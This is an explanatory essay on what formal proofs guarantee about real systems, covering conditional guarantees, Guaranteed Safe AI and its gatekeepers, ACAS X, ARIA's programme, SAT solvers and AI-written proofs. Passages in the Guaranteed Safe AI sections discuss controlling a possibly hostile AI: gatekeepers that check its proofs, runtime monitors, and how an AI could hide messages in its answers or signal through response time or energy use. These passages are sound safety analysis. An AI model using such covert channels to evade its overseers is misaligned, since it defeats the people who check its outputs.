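For ordinary software, the best-known evidence is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, published by Fonseca and colleagues in 2017. A distributed system is a set of programs on different computers that coordinate over a network. The researchers reviewed and tested three such systems that had proofs of correctness and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

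The researchers looked for bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered but found none there. Most of the bugs they found were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, and the others were in the specifications and the verification tools. This supports both sides, because the proofs eliminated the errors they were supposed to eliminate, but the systems still failed where the proofs relied on assumptions. The false proof that Lean's core checker accepted in July 2026 was a similar failure, because everyone who uses a checker assumes that it works.

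### What a conditional guarantee is worth

Every guarantee about a physical system has conditions. Ladkin, replying to Smith, proposes writing them into the guarantee. If one can prove that a program meets condition P as long as the hardware works, the guarantee should be "either the hardware has failed or P holds". If P turns out not to hold, the owner knows to call a hardware engineer instead of the programmers.

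For the tank, the full guarantee is that the level stays below 100 litres unless the sensor is wrong, the pump is too strong or responds too slowly, or something else is adding water. That guarantee was still true when the tank overflowed in the rain, because the rain was adding water. The owner can also use these exceptions as a short list of things to inspect before or after an accident.

Ladkin admits that no similar device protects against a wrong specification. Adding "or the specification is not what we wanted" would not help, because nobody could tell from the system alone whether that was true.

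Testing also depends on conditions. A day of testing in dry weather would have missed the gutter, just as the proof did. But a test on a rainy day would have revealed it even if nobody had thought about rain, because a test involves the real gutter, while a proof can use only a description of it. This is a strong reason to test systems even when they have proofs.

Barwise argues that if a model is nearly right, its conclusions will usually be nearly right too, provided the world is "continuous enough". For example, the tank's safety margin covers a sensor that reads up to 3 litres too low. The pump may run until the real level is just under 98 litres and then add 2 more, but the level still stays below 100. An unmodelled inflow is different because its effect accumulates. Even one millilitre a second would raise the level from 95 to 100 litres in about 83 minutes if nobody drew any water.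 Because the proof is supposed to hold for unlimited time, even a smaller steady inflow can't be ignored.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says that designers must deal with every assumption, but not necessarily by formal proof. The tank's owner could seal its other openings, have it inspected every month, or fit an overflow pipe. The guarantee is then about as good as these precautions. But nobody can check the assumption that no server on the internet has an undiscovered bug, so a guarantee that depends on it is worth very little. How much a proof is worth therefore depends largely on whether someone can check its premises, which varies from system to system.

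The argument about models is independent of computational difficulty. It applies to a one-line program as much as to an operating system, and it would still apply if P equaled NP. Crocker says people have told him several times that the halting problem shows nobody can prove software correct, but the argument about models does not support that claim. A perfect model of the world would not make the halting problem decidable either.

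The practical danger is that people forget the conditions. De Millo and colleagues warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe that a system cannot fail remove the precautions that would have limited the damage. Their example was Euclid, a programming language designed for verification. Its designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors, because such errors "should not occur in verified programs". Someone who left out the tank's overflow pipe because of the three-step proof would make the same mistake.

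## The reply that a conservative model is enough

The proof that the tank never overflows relied only on the fact that the pump adds at most 2 litres a second, so it also holds for a pump that adds 1.4 litres a second, or an amount that varies within that limit. It didn't need to specify how much water people draw, since drawing water cannot raise the level. When critics object that proofs cover only the model, defenders of verification point to models like this one, which can leave many details unspecified and still never be wrong about the real system.

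Such a model is an overapproximation, which means that it allows every run of the real system and possibly others. If no run of the model breaks the specification, no run of the real tank does either. The reverse does not hold, because the model may allow a run that breaks the specification but that the real tank can never produce.

Computer scientists call a quantity nondeterministic when a model sets bounds on it but assigns no probabilities to the values within them. The tank's model does not treat 1.4 litres a second as more or less likely than 2, and the proof has to hold for both. Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on mathematical guarantees for AI, gives another example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model may specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Such a model can be accurate without being exact, and she argues that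 safety guarantees mainly require accuracy.

Widening a model's bounds makes it more likely to cover what the real system does, but less can be proved from it. A model in which any amount of water may enter the tank at any time covers every possible inflow, but no controller is safe in it.

### The tank with a poor sensor and a slow pump

Suppose the tank's sensor can be wrong by up to 1 litre in either direction. A reading below 95 then means only that the level is below 96. The pump may add 2 litres before the next reading, so the level stays below 98.

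Suppose the pump also takes a second to respond to each command. Whenever the pump is running, a reading taken at most two seconds earlier showed the level below 96. The pump has added at most 4 litres since then, so the level is below 100 and the proof still holds, but with no margin left.

With another second of delay, the reading may be three seconds old and the pump may have added 6 litres. The proof then shows only that the level stays below 102, which doesn't rule out an overflow. The real tank may still be safe, since the level stays below 99.9 if its pump never adds more than 1.3 litres a second. But the model allows 2 litres a second, and at that rate the tank can overflow.

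The same calculation works for other values. If the pump stops at a reading of T litres, the sensor is wrong by at most e litres, and the pump adds at most r litres a second and responds within d seconds, the level stays below T + e + r(1 + d). With T at 95 and r at 2, this limit is at most 100 if e + 2d is at most 3. An engineer who cannot find a pump that responds faster can change another value instead. For example, with a two-second delay and a 1-litre error, stopping the pump at 93 litres keeps the level below 100 litres.

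The engineer can also use the inequality to decide what to measure, timing the pump's response with a stopwatch and checking the sensor's reading against a dipstick. If the pump responds within half a second, the guarantee holds as long as the sensor drifts by no more than 2 litres.

The model can also include the roof gutter that flooded the tank, as an inflow of at most half a litre a second that may continue forever. The proof then fails for every value of T, because the level can rise while the pump is off. This failure shows that the tank needs an overflow pipe that can carry half a litre a second, but only if someone has thought to include the gutter.

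### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying this method to AI systems. The scheme combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and overapproximate these effects where feasible.

The AI itself can remain a black box. Steve Omohundro explains in a comment on Ammann's post that he and Max Tegmark proposed "gatekeepers" in *Provably safe systems* for this reason. As with proof-carrying code, the AI must deliver a proof along with its solution, and the gatekeeper only has to check the proof.

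Omohundro also corrects a common reading of their example about DNA synthesis. They proposed that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would have to refuse everything else, not that the machine should work out which sequences are harmless to people. Unlike a list of known pathogens, a list of permitted sequences also stops a new virus. But nobody can synthesise a useful new sequence until the board has approved it.

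Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
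| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

They grade specifications similarly, from none at level 0 to a complete account of everything people might want at level 7. The tank's specification would be at level 3, which covers hand-written requirements about limited properties. One system can mix levels, for instance by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a much weaker model of the people around it.

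The guarantees also vary in strength. The strongest is a proof that the system always meets the specification in the model. A weaker one is a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. An even weaker one is an estimate of that limit that is certain to become correct with enough computation, although its error at any given time may be unknown.

### When the model may be wrong

Ammann argues that a guarantee can be a proven bound on a probability, such as "at most a 1 per cent chance that this component exceeds 15 °C". He is replying to critics who objected that advocates of this approach promise a failure rate of zero. The bound can also allow for mistakes in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

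For example, suppose the chance that something happens outside the tank's model is at most one in a million each second. The guarantee then holds with a probability of at least 99.6 per cent for an hour and 91.7 per cent for a day. For a year, the lower bound is practically zero. The value of ε also has to come from experience, and data about the tank can't show how likely its owner is to connect a gutter.

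Critics also expected guarantees to cover only short periods, but Ammann thinks short periods are often enough. Operators can deploy an AI system for a fixed period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless they have verified it again by then.

She also describes a design called black-box simplex, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple backup. Nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is safe forever, because before each step a small program checks that the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards. If it could not, the backup takes over. For the tank, the advanced controller might be a neural network that runs the pump when electricity is cheap, and the backup would simply keep the pump off. With a 1-litre sensor error and a one-second delay, the program would check whether the reading is below 95.

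A runtime monitor deals with errors in the model itself by comparing observations with what the model allows and triggering a fallback if they disagree. While the tank's pump is off, sensor error alone can make two readings differ by at most 2 litres, so a larger rise means that water is coming in from somewhere else.

However, a monitor must notice the problem in time. If the first reading is 1 litre too high and later ones are 1 litre too low, the readings will have risen by more than 2 litres only after the real level has risen by more than 4. With the gutter adding half a litre a second, this takes over eight seconds. A tank that held 98 litres when the pump stopped would have overflowed after four seconds. The fallback must also work in the situation the model left out, and turning off the pump doesn't stop water coming in from the gutter.

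Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but he commented on Ammann's post that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is true only if the guarantee is unconditional. The tank's guarantee depends on there being no other inflow, and the monitor checks that condition.

### A real case: collision avoidance in aircraft

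The US Federal Aviation Administration developed the ACAS X system to stop airliners colliding. It issues instructions to the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, but never to turn. Its specification is that no other aircraft may come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

ACAS X chooses its advice from a huge table of scores. The designers computed the table from estimates of how aircraft are likely to move, and it balances the risk of a collision against the nuisance of interrupting the pilot. Nobody designed it to be proved correct. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, therefore built a separate model, worked out in which situations each piece of advice is safe, and compared the results with the table. Their model assumes the following:

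- The system knows the position and velocity of both aircraft exactly.
- The other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and neither aircraft turns.
- The pilot begins to obey within 5 seconds and then accelerates upwards or downwards at no less than a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. (For advice that strengthens an earlier instruction, the figures are 3 seconds and a third.)
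- The pilot keeps following the advice until new advice arrives.

The model doesn't specify exactly how the pilot responds. Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same height, closing at 1,000 feet a second, and one pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more. If the pilot reacts at once but does only the minimum required, the aircraft takes about 3.1 seconds to reach that rate and gains 39 feet. It then climbs at 25 feet a second, and has gained 100 feet in total after just over 5.5 seconds. The other aircraft must still be more than 500 feet away at that point, so the advice is safe if the two start more than about 6,050 feet apart. A pilot who climbs harder gains the 100 feet sooner, so this one calculation covers infinitely many flight paths.

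Jeannin and colleagues turned this reasoning into general formulas that also allow for delays and for aircraft already climbing or descending. They used a theorem prover for hybrid systems to prove that if every piece of advice satisfies the formulas, the aircraft never come too close. They then checked the advice at each of the table's 648,591,384,375 points.

With a three-second delay, 2.3 per cent of the points, or about 15 billion, were counterexamples, meaning that the table's advice failed the check although other advice would have passed. The remaining 97.7 per cent included points at which no available advice could be proved safe. When Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, counted only the roughly 196 billion points at which no earlier advice was in force, they again found about 15 billion counterexamples, which is between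 7 and 8 per cent.

In one counterexample from the 2015 paper, the pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute towards an aircraft that is 1,200 feet higher, 4,000 feet away and descending at the same rate. If neither pilot does anything, they pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who follows this advice levels off in the path of the descending aircraft, and about 20 seconds later the two are within 67 feet of each other vertically. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the designers began to improve. According to the 2016 paper, the ACAS X team had independently found a very similar case by simulation.

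Many counterexamples were false alarms. ACAS X often gives mild advice first and strengthens it later, but in the model the first advice had to be enough by itself. In 2016 the researchers worked out when advice is "safeable", meaning that later advice can still prevent a collision. This is the same idea as checking that a backup controller could still rescue the system. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration.

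Some of the remaining cases look serious. In one, both aircraft are descending, and the other aircraft is 300 feet above the pilot's and slowly approaching. The table advises the pilot to maintain the descent. The fastest descent it can advise later is only 500 feet a minute faster than the aircraft is already descending, and by then it is also too late to climb. Advising "Do not descend" at the start would have been safe.

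The proof covers the formulas, and Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison with the table a thorough test, "but not a verification". In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the table's points, and they had not checked the values in between. They also left out its adjustments for nearby ground and for coordination with other aircraft. Even so, the proof gave them a standard for judging billions of situations without simulating what would follow from each. But according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and a newer method derives the formulas for the safe regions automatically.

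The assumption that the other aircraft flies straight was the easiest to criticise, and later work removed it. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may do anything within certain limits, even steer towards a collision. It proves that, under stated conditions, the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. The limits are necessary because nobody can guarantee an escape from an aircraft that is more manoeuvrable in every way.

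### Is known physics a complete base?

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the most ambitious world models could rest on the laws of physics. The remaining gaps in physics, such as quantum gravity, make no difference to present AI systems. A specification could also require the system to stay within conditions where physical theories are known to be accurate. Omohundro goes furthest, arguing that known physics is a complete base for models of everyday things. Tegmark and Omohundro would build such models in layers, as scientists do when they describe fluids in terms of molecules, molecules in terms of atoms, and atoms in terms of elementary particles.

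Opponents answer that engineers do not work this way. Engineering models summarise measurements made under particular conditions and may fail under others. For example, engineers know that water freezes at 0 °C from measurement, not from the equations for electrons and nuclei. Simulations that start from those equations need approximations too, and the freezing point they predict depends on which ones are used. The 0 °C rule also has exceptions, since small droplets of very pure water can stay liquid almost down to −40 °C.

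Water expands by about 9 per cent when it freezes. If 95 litres in the tank freeze, they become nearly 104, although the proof's conclusion was that the level would never reach 100. The model included water only as a liquid, so it was not an overapproximation of a tank outdoors in winter.

The engineer can repair the model without quantum mechanics by assuming that the water may freeze at any time and expand by up to 10 per cent. If the pump stops at a reading of 85, the level stays below 90 litres even with the 1-litre error and one-second delay, and below 99 litres even if all the water freezes. This assumes that the sensor still works in ice. Because the model allows freezing at any time, it also covers supercooled droplets.

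The example supports each side on a different point. No unknown law of nature was involved, as Omohundro would expect, and a model built up from basic physics would have included ice even if nobody had thought of frost. That would be a real advantage over a local model. But nobody can compute a tank of water from its particles, so in practice someone does have to think of frost. (Whether models with continuous quantities can be decided even in principle is a separate question.)

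Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics needs data about starting conditions. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that do not follow from physics alone.

### Viruses, minds and closed domains

Ammann responds to the objection that nobody can simulate a whole human body by asking only whether a virus can enter a human cell. To enter, a virus needs a protein that interacts with one on the cell's surface. One could therefore model every pair of viral and human surface proteins within a tiny patch of membrane. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect a person. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, since an overapproximation usually rules out some acceptable cases along with the harmful ones.

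The proposal greatly reduces the problem, but each of those models must be reliable enough to rule out entry, and a single missed pair makes the conclusion false. People's proteins also vary, and viruses mutate. Ammann says the larger defence system she would build on this is beyond current capabilities.

It is harder to bound what a message can do to a person's mind. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. For some systems, it is enough to bound what people can do and ignore what they think. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people nondeterministically, which is how Cleaveland and colleagues treat the other pilot. The Cleaveland proof assumes a limit on how fast an aircraft can accelerate and does not depend on why its pilot would climb. But if the danger is that an AI system will manipulate someone, the harm comes through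 what that person thinks.

Another commenter borrowed an idea from Ammann's post, which is to stop an AI system from hiding messages in its solutions by requiring it to prove that each solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, so each use conveys at most one bit of its choosing. If 1,024 schedules were equally acceptable, its choice among them could convey ten bits. The commenter proposed assuming that people are safe from manipulation by messages below a certain number of bits, and limiting use of the AI so that the total stays below that number.

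The same commenter pointed out that nobody knows a good value for N, and that an AI could also send signals through its response time or energy use. The method also excludes conversation, because an ordinary question has a vast number of acceptable answers. The person who had asked about psychology wanted to know what fraction of economically valuable work would be left.

Ammann accepts much of this. She does not think the approach suits chatbots, chaotic systems, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, and argues that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI could do.

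Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about current and near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are needed. He considers it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible, calls the approach vaporware, and asks for a demonstration. His complaint about the shifting scope is fair, although he notes that the two arguments often come from different people. His claim about feasibility is much more plausible for open domains, but it is too strong for closed ones, because the ACAS X model has been used to prove something useful about real aircraft.

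Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that it is reasonable to assume sufficiently accurate world models are possible, because an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be able to predict the world well. But the AI only has to predict the course of events its plan follows, so its success wouldn't show that a model can cover every possible course of events, as a guarantee requires. The AI's knowledge may also be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can audit. Their more convincing point is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

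### What ARIA's programme has changed

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The programme aimed to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical domains, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

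In November 2025 the programme cancelled an £18 million strand that would have paid one organisation to develop the machine learning the programme needed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

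The programme then dropped a planned funding call for applications that combine software with physical processes and made cybersecurity its main focus. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

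Much of the programme's work is still in progress. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, which together are supposed to produce a single dissertation-length definition of languages for overapproximating many kinds of system. One applied team has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the chains, and begun working with industrial partners. A call that closed on 1 July 2026 offered funding to teams that would verify security-critical components or try to break them. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann intends to return to physical systems as the tools mature.

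ARIA's stated reasons for these changes do not include any failure of conservative models of physical systems. But the cancelled call was for the kind of demonstration Hatfield-Dodds had asked for, so his challenge remains largely unanswered.

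## Whether worst-case hardness shows up in practice

The hardness theorems describe the worst input of each size, so engineers cannot use them to predict how much effort it will take to verify a particular chip or kernel. The relevant evidence is how well automatic solvers do on the formulas engineers give them, and how much work it has taken to prove real programs correct.

### Solving formulas with a million variables

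A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a formula is satisfiable. Chip designers and verification tools give these solvers formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, sometimes millions, and the solvers solve many of them within minutes or hours. Trying every combination of values for a million variables would take 2^1,000,000 attempts. The solvers' speed on these formulas does not conflict with the NP-completeness of the problem, because they are not fast on every formula.

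The basic method dates from 1962. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values this forces, and goes back to try the opposite value if it reaches a contradiction. In 1996, João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah presented a solver that also worked out the reason for each contradiction and added it to the formula as a new condition. This is called clause learning.

For example, suppose a formula contains these three conditions among thousands of others:

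1. Not a, or b.
2. Not b, or not c, or d.
3. Not b, or not c, or not d.

The solver guesses that a is true, and condition 1 then forces b to be true. Next it guesses values for 20 variables unrelated to these conditions, and then guesses that c is true. Condition 2 now forces d to be true, while condition 3 forces it to be false. The older method could reach the same contradiction for every combination of the 20 unrelated variables, about a million times in all. With clause learning, the solver traces the contradiction to b and c and adds the condition "not b, or not c". It then returns to the point where b became true, and the new condition immediately makes c false.

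If a formula has no solution, the list of conditions the solver added proves this, and a proof checker can confirm it. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to show that any colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 in red and blue contains three numbers of the same colour that satisfy a² + b² = c². The proof was about 200 terabytes long.

### Why some formulas are easy and others are not

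In 2003, Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman proposed that many practical formulas contain a small set of variables, which they called a backdoor. Once those variables have values, a simple, fast procedure solves the rest of the formula. One formula from a logistics problem had 6,783 variables and a backdoor of only 12, which have just 4,096 possible combinations of values. Formulas that come from programs plausibly have small backdoors, because most of their variables stand for intermediate results that follow from the inputs.

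Another explanation is that practical formulas have a hidden structure. Carlos Ansótegui, Jesús Giráldez-Cru and Jordi Levy found in 2012 that the variables of industrial formulas tend to form clusters with few connections between them, like the modules of a circuit. Clustering cannot be the whole explanation, because Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia showed in 2016 that random formulas with such clusters can still be hard for clause learning.

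Some short formulas are impractical for clause learning to solve. One family states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole, which is impossible because there are more pigeons than holes. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that any refutation using only the kind of step on which clause learning relies must grow exponentially with n, so better guessing cannot help. A solver that uses counting arguments can refute these formulas easily, although other formulas are hard for it.

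Random formulas with three variables in each condition are hardest to solve when they have about 4.27 conditions per variable. Some of these formulas with a few hundred variables take longer than industrial formulas with a million.

Hard formulas also occur in engineering. Clause learning does badly on multiplier circuits, so engineers often verify those with algebra instead. Finding a modern cipher's key from a message and its encrypted form can be written as a satisfiability problem, and the security of online banking depends on nobody being able to solve it.

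The systems that engineers build are often far from the worst case, but no known theory reliably predicts from a formula how long a solver will take, so engineers mostly have to run the solver to find out.

### What proofs have cost people

Solvers alone are rarely enough to prove a whole program correct, so people have had to supply invariants and lemmas. The best-known case is seL4, a very small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. Its proof has 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C, and took 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

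In their 2009 paper on the kernel, Gerwin Klein and colleagues attributed 9 of the 20 person-years to tools and libraries and 11 to the proof itself. They expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about 6 person-years.

Schneier (2009), in *Proving a Computer Program's Correctness*, put the seL4 proof at about 30 person-years for 7,500 lines of code, or 250 lines per person-year. At that rate, he calculated, verifying the 50 million lines of Linux or Windows would take 200,000 person-years. A reader of his post argued that verifying even the simplest programs could become a huge task, because a program with just 32 "if" statements has 2^32 combinations of outcomes. seL4 has many more than 32 branches, but its proof doesn't go through the combinations one by one.

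The other landmark is CompCert, a compiler that translates C into machine-level instructions, with a proof that the translation preserves what the program does. Its first version was 42,000 lines of Rocq and took three person-years over five years, according to *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (Dafny, 2025) reports that the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Both projects produced 10,000 to 14,000 lines per person-year, so the effort seems to have depended mainly on how much proof there was to write.

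In a 2015 study, Daniel Matichuk and colleagues, including Klein, looked for a way to predict the length of a proof before anyone writes it. They examined 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other large projects, with about 215,000 lines of proof in all. They measured the size of each statement by counting the definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly. Proof length grew roughly with the square of this number, so a statement that needed 200 definitions would have a proof about four times as long as one that needed 100. If proof length had instead doubled with every 10 definitions, the longer proof would have been about a thousand times as long as the shorter one.

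This study is the most direct evidence that the effort required for real proofs does not grow as fast as it would in the worst case. However, it could include only lemmas that somebody had proved, and the seL4 team had designed the kernel with its proof in mind.

### Proofs written by AI

If labour was the main obstacle, reducing it should make a large difference, and AI systems have been doing so since 2025. That year, Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues tested whether AI models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 per cent in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and 27 per cent in Lean. Those tasks were mostly small, but a year later AI systems were verifying whole libraries.

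The most widely quoted result is the verification of curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library written in Rust. It covers only this library, which the Signal messaging app uses, although Inc. Russia described it as a verification of Signal's protocol. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, gave Claude the code, a contract for each public function stating what it guarantees to its callers, and a library of trusted mathematical facts. Claude wrote all the intermediate specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours, at a cost of $466.99. The developers who first verified the library had reported that it took three people five months of focused work.

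Sun and colleagues warn that the two times are not directly comparable. The five months are calendar time rather than hours worked, and the 11.4 hours leave out the time people spent writing the contracts and deciding the order in which to prove things. Their second result avoids some of these problems because nobody had verified the program before, although it was also much smaller than the first. The program implements the ChaCha20 cipher, and once people had written the specification, the proofs took 15 minutes and cost $4.14.

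Hardness appeared at one step in the verification of curve25519-dalek. Verus passes each proof step to an automatic solver, and giving the solver more time did not help with the most difficult step. Two Claude models each proved that step by splitting it into smaller lemmas, a task that used to require a person.

Google DeepMind verified part of the Signal protocol. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proved the core cryptographic protections down to individual machine instructions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million on the compiled program. The work took four weeks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify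 a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that it covered a small test program for one-to-one conversations, not all of Signal's library, and left out key generation. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation sped up the project, and DeepMind did not disclose the cost.

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem worked on a much larger collection of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Fuzz tests call part of a library with random inputs and watch for crashes. Claude turned such tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points cannot crash under stated conditions, as RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* explains. It also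 found bugs that years of testing had missed, including one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

Several start-ups now sell this kind of work. Harmonic has an AI agent that handles C programs and chip designs, and Inc. Russia reports that chip makers including Nvidia are testing it. Clark Barrett of Stanford, a co-author of the curve25519-dalek study, is a founder of &Truth. The company has raised $70 million and aims to automate verification for every programming language. Barrett told the New York Times reporter Metz that the methods behind recent mathematical proofs can also verify software. Metz adds that training AI for software is significantly harder, because software is messier than mathematics.

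### Moving and repairing old proofs

A proof also needs maintenance, because both the program and the tools change. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a set of memory operations that Quentin Ochem of AdaCore, a company that makes verification tools, had proved correct seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the latest version of the prover could no longer confirm it because it used different rules of thumb in its search. Ochem expected the repair to take several days and had kept postponing it. With a few hints, an AI agent finished it in about an hour, most of which was spent running the prover. At his request, the agent then made the proof easier for the prover, cutting the time allowed for each step from 600 seconds to 120.

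Ochem describes a common practical effect of hardness. A solver may find a proof quickly with one set of heuristics and fail with another, and nobody can predict which steps will fail. In his case, people or AI could fix the failed steps by adding intermediate statements.

In a larger example, one expert directing a group of AI agents translated the core of CompCert's current version, about 149,000 lines, from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The agents completed all 4,908 proofs. Only three of the expert's 1,071 instructions or replies told the agents how to solve a technical problem, and most of the rest were about organising the work. In Galois' earlier post *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, the author similarly acted as Claude's "project manager".

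The port is evidence about the labour of writing proofs rather than the discovery of new ones, because the agents had a complete proof to follow, though they had to find new arguments where Lean and Rocq differ. GPT-6 Astra spent another 24 hours changing the new compiler to produce faster programs and extending the correctness proof to cover the changes. Wang and colleagues found that, on a set of small tests, these programs took 11.7 per cent less time to run than those produced by the original compiler.

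New proofs have also become faster to produce. According to Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, verifying the part of the Move programming language that checks how programs share access to memory took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it.

### Very long proofs in mathematics

Mathematics offers a separate test of whether length is an obstacle. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a human proof of about 15,000 pages. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote this version in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Because the proof already existed, the main task was to write it out in full detail,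 which would have taken people a huge amount of labour.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, had no existing proof to translate into Lean. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with Claude. A day later the Lean FRO announced that it had "full confidence" in the proof after running it through Lean's checker, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The checker has versions in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in all of them.

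People found the result much harder to understand. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich asks himself whether he understands the proof and answers "Not yet". Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

The first proof someone finds may be far longer than necessary. Five days after the announcement of a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a version with 76,000 lines appeared, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The 2005 formal proof of the four-colour theorem has about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Lines in different languages are only roughly comparable,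 but 76,000 is well below the 200,000 lines of proof for seL4.

These results do not affect the complexity theorems, because the Riemann hypothesis is a single statement. Some simple questions also remain open. Nobody has determined whether Antihydra, a six-state machine that resembles the Collatz problem, ever halts, although its program is a table with only twelve entries.

Mathematics also shows that the pattern Matichuk and colleagues found does not always hold. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state once the basic terms are defined, but finding a proof took 167 years. Proofs about software usually contain a great many steps, but most of the steps need no new mathematical idea, because programmers had some ordinary reason to expect the code to work. Cheap labour therefore helps a great deal with these proofs.

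### How much software this covers

For the systems people have chosen to verify, labour limited the search for proofs more than the theorems on hardness and undecidability did. People had already proved a kernel and a compiler correct by hand, and AI systems now do the same kind of work in much less time, without any breakthrough on P versus NP. These cases count against the claim that proofs of real programs are out of reach because verification is NP-complete or undecidable.

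But people chose these systems partly because they looked feasible to verify. Sun and colleagues picked curve25519-dalek because it already had a human proof to compare with, and the ChaCha20 program because it was small and had a published standard. They say their results may overstate how well the method would do on an unfamiliar library. A fairer test would try to prove randomly chosen programs correct and report how many attempts failed.

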